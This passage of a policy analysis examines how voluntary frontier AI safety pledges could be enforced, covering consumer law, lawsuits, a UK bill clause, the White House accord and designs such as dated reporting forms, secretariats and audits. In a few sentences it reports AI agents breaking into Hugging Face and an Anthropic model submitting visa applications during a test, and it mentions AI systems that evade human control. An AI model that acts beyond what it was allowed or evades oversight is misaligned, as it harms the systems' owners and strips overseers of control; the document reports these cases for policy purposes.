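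OpenAI's claim that its wording was ambiguous would face a stricter test under California law than it did when OpenAI used it to answer critics. The state's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risks exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption applies only to statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. If a case reached court, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

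The September dispute over missing risk tiers also raises the question of whether OpenAI must follow the framework it published in May 2026 or its older Preparedness Framework. If a company could choose between two documents after each release, the duty to follow its framework would barely constrain it. California requires large developers to publish the framework they follow, so it seems OpenAI should be held to the May document, at least for models released after it.

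By early December, the European Commission had only had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for four months. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act came almost two years after it opened the case, so the lack of a fine is little indication of whether companies are complying.

### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer protection law can apply to a public promise even if no statute required anyone to make it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

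1. The company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead people.
2. Consumers who were acting reasonably would have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

The FTC has used this power against Google over a voluntary scheme. Under the Safe Harbor programme, American companies could promise to follow certain privacy principles when handling Europeans' data. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had broken those principles, and its own privacy policy, when it used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network called Buzz. Google settled without paying a fine, but accepted 20 years of independent privacy audits. A year later it paid $22.5 million over an allegation that it had broken that settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

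The settlement turned a voluntary promise into an order that the FTC could enforce with fines. A safety pledge could become enforceable in the same way, but only if the FTC chose to act, because private parties cannot sue under the federal law.

California lets private parties sue over unfair competition and false advertising. In 2002, the state's Supreme Court allowed one such case against Nike to proceed. Marc Kasky, an activist, had accused the company of making false public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which the constitution protects, but the court held that the statements could count as commercial speech. Nike later settled for $1.5 million.

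That case would be harder to bring today, because California's voters restricted such lawsuits in 2004. A private claimant must now have lost money or property because of the practice. In a case about deception, the claimant must usually also have relied on the false statement. A business that paid for Gemini because it believed Google's safety promises might qualify. Someone who used the free version would struggle to show a loss. A private claimant who wins can get a court order to stop the practice and some money back, but not ordinary damages.

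Even then, to prove deception, the claimant would normally need to show that the statement was false or misleading when the company made it, for example because the company never intended to do what it promised. Breaking the promise is not enough. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague or aspirational statements, and a company could easily argue that a promise to do something "as appropriate" is too vague to support a claim.

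A company's later claims about its record may carry more legal risk than the original pledge. In August 2025, Google stated that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A court could treat that statement as a claim of fact, but a claimant would still have to show that it was untrue and that it mattered to customers.

A 2005 EU consumer law directive could apply to broken summit pledges. Under the directive, a company may be misleading consumers if it tells them it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks that code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework could count as firm, but much of paragraph I in the Seoul commitments could not. A regulator would also have to show that the company had used the pledge in its marketing.

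Lawyers are also debating whether to use FTC rules, the federal law against computer hacking or a new statute against developers whose agents break into other people's systems (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Existing law may not clearly settle these cases. Unlike a late safety report, they involve identifiable victims.

### The lawsuit by Public Citizen

On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology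 could threaten humanity.

All five defendants' AI businesses signed the Seoul commitments, but the argument Claims Journal describes is about danger rather than broken promises. A practice can be unfair under California law without being deceptive. Under one of several tests courts have used, a practice is unfair if its harm outweighs its benefits. The leaders' warnings support this argument because the companies can't easily dismiss them as critics' exaggerations, but warnings that harm might happen fall far short of proving that it is likely.

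The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property. In 2023, California's Supreme Court made this easier by letting organisations count staff time and other resources they had spent countering a practice that threatened their work. Resources spent only on preparing a lawsuit don't count.

The companies may argue that California has already decided how to regulate frontier AI. SB 53 requires reports and frameworks but does not prohibit development, and courts cannot use the unfair competition law to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted. The nonprofits could reply that a duty to report on a risky activity isn't permission to carry it out. That seems the better reading of SB 53, though a judge may be reluctant to halt a whole industry under a general business law.

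If the nonprofits won, they would get far more than any summit pledge contains. But their win would not count as a consequence of breaking a pledge on the five-level scale, because their claim would be the same if the companies had never signed anything in Seoul.

### Britain's clause on AI developers

The UK had no comparable law when its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage AI's risks. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he announced that the government would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. The bill is mainly about protecting essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from cyberattacks.

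The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that the changes might cover near-miss reporting and AI systems that evade human control. Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Seoul signatories had promised much the same in paragraph IV more than two years earlier.

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

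Smith's main objection is that the clause could reach developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre used an American model, the model's developer might fall within the bill as a critical supplier. She also complained that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left little time to examine it. That criticism is fair for a power this large, and it is stronger because the details are left to secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely.

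Smith is less convincing on how much this clause would delay model releases. She cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU's higher figure may reflect its stricter laws. But the UK had no law on frontier AI safety, so much of the delay must have other causes, and the figures don't show how much the clause would add.

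Industry reaction was mixed. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), a policy director at the security company Palo Alto Networks said the effect of mandatory incident reporting would depend on who it covered and how the government defined "frontier" and "incident". She added that reporting needed to be accompanied by close monitoring of what agents do, since companies often discovered incidents months late. An executive at Okta, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, wanted the government to consider kill switches.

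The clause could make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but AISI would still depend on the US government. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the latest models, and that AISI had only recently resumed its tests, including those of Gemini 4 Argon. A British legal duty would give a developer a reason to cooperate, but it could not cancel an American order. A company facing both the duty and a conflicting order might withhold the model from British customers.

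The bill was close to becoming law in early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Ministers had separately been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs* (2026).

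Even if the clause passes in the form Smith describes, it will cover only part of the Seoul text. It could give the government access to models, which paragraph I leaves to each company's discretion, at least for models that essential services use. But neither she nor the government describes a duty to publish safety reports, so a developer that released a model in Britain the way Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably still not break British law.

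## Proposals for holding companies to future summit pledges

Frontier developers backed two new voluntary texts in late 2026, the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles, but neither would have done much about the shortfalls that followed the Seoul summit. The accord adds outside auditors and some deadlines, but companies need not publish what the auditors find and face no known penalty for missing a deadline. The principles have no deadlines or checks. Probably the easiest improvement would be for companies to attach dates to their promises and for a small permanent body to record publicly who has kept them. Such a body would have listed Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro as missing the day after the model's release, although that might not have made Google publish it any sooner.

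### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. All six had also signed the Seoul commitments. The accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, describes four layers of control:

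1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

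Seoul signatories consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The accord calls for an outside assessor without that qualification, which is an important improvement. The board committee could help too. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A committee that heard directly from auditors might have learned of such concerns.

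But the accord's four layers include no danger thresholds, no promise to hold back an unsafe model and no duty to tell the public anything. The companies made promises on all three at Seoul, so the accord can only supplement the Seoul commitments.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

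| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
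| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee | Little, since this is only an aim |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date in the table before its auditor assesses anything. The companies and the government also hadn't fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese article based on Semafor's reporting.

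The task force is the body most likely to ask whether companies have done what they agreed to do. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*). By then it had taken its first "action", after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force is a standing group that meets the companies and agrees dates with them, which is more than any host set up after Seoul. But it is not clear that its job is to judge compliance, and LaCasse, who calls the deadlines "binding", says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

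Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for someone from outside to get into these models, even though the accord relies on outside auditors. When he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as deception.

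Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that left other questions open.

The White House had sounded much firmer about its 2023 pledges. Jeff Zients, then the president's chief of staff, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, Michigan Public (2023) reported. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of those pledges in 2025, under a different president, and no federal penalty is known to have followed. A promise of enforcement does little to hold companies to their pledges if it depends on who is in office.

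### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the principles, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable".

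It isn't clear that any company has promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies only as participants who contributed to the principles, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. A company could have helped draft the principles and welcomed them without agreeing to follow them.

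Nobody checks compliance with the Dumfries principles, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Thesis9 argues that they could still be useful because campaigners can quote them when a company acts differently. PauseAI used the Seoul text this way against Google, but that text included a specific promise about outside testers, and most of the Dumfries headings are broader. Some of the "practical implications" that accompany each heading are more definite. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human about the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice.

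Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers had to turn them into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed them but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

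| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | One, for safety frameworks | Five, mostly for setting up teams and standards | None |
| Who checks | Nobody | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Nobody |
| What companies owe the public | An account of how they carry out their promises, with exceptions | An announced roadmap for safety controls | Nothing specific |
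| Penalty for a breach | None | None known | None |

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The Manchester Compact would be an agreement between governments on Andy Burnham's four guardrails for AI, which include independent checks on developers. Burnham described it to the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that it is still a proposal, which Burnham is asking other governments to support.

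The most promising part is the work he has given AISI, which is due to set out standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. If these define an adequate safety report or an independent check, governments could judge companies by the same criteria, and a developer could no longer interpret every vague phrase in its own favour. Governments that had agreed on the standards would also have a clearer right to question developers than the UK had over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

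The plan depends on countries that disagree about much of it. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, also mentions pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British government. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests a smaller group could go ahead first. But a coalition without the United States would not include the home government of 11 of the 20 Seoul signatories.

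The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, but the leaders' summit is not until November, and Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow, according to Thesis9, citing Politico. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling every five months. If that continued, the tasks would become about five times as long (2^(12/5)) in the 12 months to November 2027.

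The Compact could also delay British legislation, much as the hate speech code probably delayed the EU's law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law. Burnham could reduce this risk by setting a date after which the UK would legislate alone.

The AI summits continue separately from the G20, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss government could try several of the designs below without waiting for a G20 agreement. Some designs come from companies or campaigners, and others adapt arrangements that worked elsewhere.

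### Dated promises on a standard form

Vague wording protected several companies after Seoul. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* had already called the 2023 White House pledges vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. In its letter, PauseAI asked Google for a timetable and a list of testers. The lack of a common reporting format weakened the Munich accord on elections.

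All of this could go into one short form, due on the day the public can first use a model, whatever the company calls the release. The company would give:

- the dates on which its main safety tests began and ended;
- the result for each danger threshold in its framework;
- the name of every outside tester and the date each one got the model, or a statement that there were none;
- anything it has withheld, and the reason.

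A good system card already includes most of this information, so the form would take a careful developer little extra work. It would take more work for a company that finishes its tests after release, but that company should already be reluctant to release the model. The exceptions for dangerous and commercially sensitive information could stay, as long as companies had to say publicly when they were using them.

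Safety staff might rush their tests to meet the deadline or write answers with little detail. Rubio-Licht reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries about outside evaluations "ending up as a checkbox exercise", and a form made of boxes makes that more likely. Companies may also focus on what the form measures and neglect risks that are harder to record.

xAI's experience suggests another problem, since the company removed numerical limits from its framework after its rules became enforceable. A deadline that applies to everyone is harder to weaken, because no signatory can rewrite it alone. The hosts should therefore set common dates and leave thresholds, on which experts still disagree, for later.

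### A permanent secretariat

A small permanent secretariat could check whether companies keep their pledges, a job no summit host took on. It could collect the forms, keep a public list of what was missing and publish a compliance report before each summit.

Having staff whose job is to list missing reports would also help when governments wait for one another to complain. The staff would not have to decide each time whether a complaint is worth the trouble, and no single government would take the blame for complaining.

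The secretariat need not be expensive. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, graded all 16 original signatories by itself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already publishes companies' answers to a common questionnaire about a voluntary G7 code on AI, but it does not judge whether they have kept their promises. The secretariat would need permission to make those judgements, and the governments that pay for it might object. The American government, for example, might refuse to support a body that could criticise American companies.

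A published list may also change little. Investors and the press mostly ignored companies that missed their emissions targets, and The Midas Project's failing grades had not led companies to publish their missing frameworks by December 2025. An official list would have more influence than a campaigner's, but probably not enough to sway a little-known company. Still, one study of environmental treaties found no sign that monitoring deterred countries from joining, so the hosts would risk little by publishing one.

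Reporting only before each summit would be too infrequent. The Paris and New Delhi summits were a year apart, and a developer can release several models in that time. The secretariat would need to update its list within days of each release.

### A session where companies answer

Summits so far have given companies many chances to announce new promises. Future summits could also hold a formal session on old ones, where each company with an unexplained shortfall would have a fixed amount of time to explain it. The secretariat would present the record, governments would ask questions, and the host would publish a transcript. The session would give governments the right to question companies about their shortfalls, which is the most obvious omission from the Seoul text.

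The British business committee's hearing in October 2026 shows that large developers will turn up to be questioned. But Anthropic later refused to give the committee the redacted parts of METR's report, and a right to question a company does not include a right to see its documents. A summit session would therefore work best on matters that the company has already had to report on a form.

The session would cost officials little, but it would make the summit less pleasant for the host. A host government that wants companies to announce investments has a strong incentive to shorten the session or hold it in private, so the secretariat should decide who appears.

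The companies with the worst records might stay away from the summits. xAI and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and neither would have had to attend a summit. The secretariat could publish the questions that absent companies left unanswered. This mild penalty would be better than letting their absence go unnoticed, but it would have little effect on a company that had lost interest in the summits.

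### Independent audit

An auditor with access to internal records could have established whether Google finished its tests before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading developers now support some form of outside checking, though they favour different kinds:

| Design | Backer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor hired by the company | Signatories of the White House accord | Simple to arrange | The company chooses and pays its own judge |
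| Evaluators embedded in the company | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; the FRONTIER Act, backed by OpenAI | They see the work as it happens | They may come to depend on the company's goodwill |
| Testing by rival developers | Elon Musk | Rivals have the skills and computers | Rivals may exaggerate faults, steal ideas or agree to go easy on one another |

Amodei's version is the most relevant to broken pledges. Rubio-Licht reports that he wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" so they can verify whether a company is following its safety practices and commitments. Musk's version would reach furthest abroad, because he wants "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part.

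Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees creates a security risk, because anyone with that access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Companies will therefore want to restrict what evaluators see. Few people have the skills to do the evaluations, and many of them have worked for the companies they would be checking or may hope to.

Making the findings public is a harder problem. Anthropic's redactions kept much of METR's evidence private, and under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

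It would help to amend the accord so that the auditor publishes a one-page statement for each major release, saying whether the tests were complete and whether the company had followed its own framework. The statement would reveal no technical secrets. People have argued for years about whether audits should be compulsory and whether outsiders need to conduct them. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, a summary of comments to a US agency, found general support for audits but disagreement on both points.

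### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or bar those who break the rules.

Such a body could address a central weakness of the Seoul text, which lets each company set its own thresholds and assess its own compliance. Its staff would understand the technology and could update a test much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Developers might also accept a common standard more readily if they knew their rivals had to meet it, as the two-developer game suggests.

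But FINRA's power depends on the law. Most brokers that deal with the public must be members, so expulsion can end their business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a similar body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. A developer that disliked its rules could leave and keep selling its models.

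Without legal backing, the new body would be more like Responsible Care, whose members faced no real threat of expulsion, than like the nuclear industry's institute, which was supported by a regulator. The founders would also be judging themselves, and the Future of Life Institute found that all three had weakened or dropped promises to pause. They could write standards that they already meet and that smaller companies can't afford. Such agreements between competitors may also raise antitrust questions.

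A testing body founded by AI developers would be worth having even without enforcement powers if governments could later act on its results. For example, a government could decline to buy any model that had failed the body's tests. The founders could make that possible by publishing every result from the start, including their own models' failures.

### Losing invitations or public contracts

Excluding a company would be a sanction, the fourth level on the scale from the opening section. A summit host could refuse to invite a company with unexplained gaps in its record, or a government could refuse to buy the company's models.

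Withholding a summit invitation probably wouldn't deter a company from breaking its pledges. By the earlier calculation for fines, a penalty with a one-in-four chance of being imposed must be at least four times what the company gains from rushing a release. Missing a few days of meetings and publicity is unlikely to be that large a loss. The host would lose more than the company, since a summit on frontier AI without Google or OpenAI would achieve little.

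Government contracts are more promising. IAPP's summary mentions using them for self-attestation, in which suppliers declare that they meet a standard. A ministry could ask every bidder to supply the standard form and confirm that it is accurate. A false answer could then become a matter of contract law, even though the original pledge was voluntary. This would also give frontier AI a large buyer willing to turn suppliers away, as the Amazon Soy Moratorium had.

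A rule that excludes companies from government contracts has to apply to every supplier, whether or not it signed the Seoul commitments. If the rule excluded only companies that had broken the commitments, a developer that never signed would be better off than one that signed and fell short, which would discourage companies from signing.

The rule might force the government to go without the best model, which would be hard to defend if that model found security flaws that others missed. Ministers would be tempted to exempt the companies they most needed, which are also the ones whose compliance matters most. A government could make the rule easier to keep by applying it only to new contracts and only for missing documents, which a company can supply quickly, rather than for disputed judgments about risk.

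### A legal backstop

Only law can stop a company from abandoning or rewriting its pledge. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce AI's risks to Americans, Duball reports. In an open letter in December, Bill Gates asked Congress for mandatory safety disclosures and a standalone AI regulator, according to LaCasse.

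Statutes in California and the EU already cover several of the Seoul promises. A law written to back up summit pledges could go further by copying part of the EU's law on online platforms, under which a company offers a commitment and the regulator makes it binding. If the company broke its commitment, the regulator would not have to prove that anyone had been misled or harmed.

If a regulator could enforce every sentence of a pledge, companies might promise less and have lawyers word their pledges cautiously. The law would therefore need a minimum list of commitments, such as the standard form, that every company would have to make. Legislators would also have to update the list, because a fixed test for dangerous capabilities can become useless within a year.

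Politics is a bigger obstacle in the short term. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive". The British government has put international agreement first. A regulator also has to be willing to use a backstop once it exists.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro under two of these designs

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro can be used to compare the White House accord with a dated promise backed by a secretariat. If Google had promised to file the standard form on the day of public release and missed that date, the secretariat would have listed the form as missing the next day and given the company 14 days to explain. If it received no adequate reply, it would have published a finding that Google broke its promise.

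| Date | What Google did | What the secretariat would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Released the model with no safety report | Waited for the form, due that day |
| 26 March | Published nothing on safety | Listed the form as missing and written to Google |
| 9 April | Had still not told reporters whether AISI had tested the model | Published a finding of breach, unless Google had filed the form or justified the delay |
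| 16 April | Published a short model card | Marked the form incomplete, without results on dangerous capabilities or outside testers |
| 28 April | Published the results but not the testers' names | Listed only the details of outside testers as missing |
| 29 August | Told TIME that AISI got the model after release | Added AISI's role, 156 days after first asking |
| February 2026 | Attended the New Delhi summit | Asked Google to explain the gaps in a public session |

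A finding on 9 April would have been close to an official reproach, the third level on the scale. No company reached that level over the Seoul commitments. The finding would also have come almost three months before a British minister first answered MPs' questions about Google. Google could not have used the label "experimental" as an excuse, because the form is due on the day the public gets access.

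The table is based on what Google actually did, but a company that expects a public finding may act differently. Google maintained that it had run its tests before release. If so, it could have filled in the dates and most of the results on 25 March. If the important tests were still running, it would have had to admit that, delay the release or give false dates.

If the White House accord had been in force instead, Google would not have had to publish a report on 25 March, and the public might not have learned anything sooner. If Google had already set up its internal team, auditor and board committee, the auditor could have found out that day which tests were complete and told the committee. But the auditor would have had no deadline, and a committee satisfied with Google's controls could have decided not to act on the missing report.

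The accord would have helped more if the tests themselves were poor. A secretariat that checks forms can see that a company left a box blank, but it can't easily tell whether a test for chemical weapons was adequate. An auditor might have asked why Google's experts did not assess the model's open-ended answers in chemistry.

The summit session would have come too late to affect the release. Google had largely corrected the problem with Gemini 3 Pro by February 2026, so governments might have spent the time better on Mistral, which had missed the deadline for its safety framework by a year.
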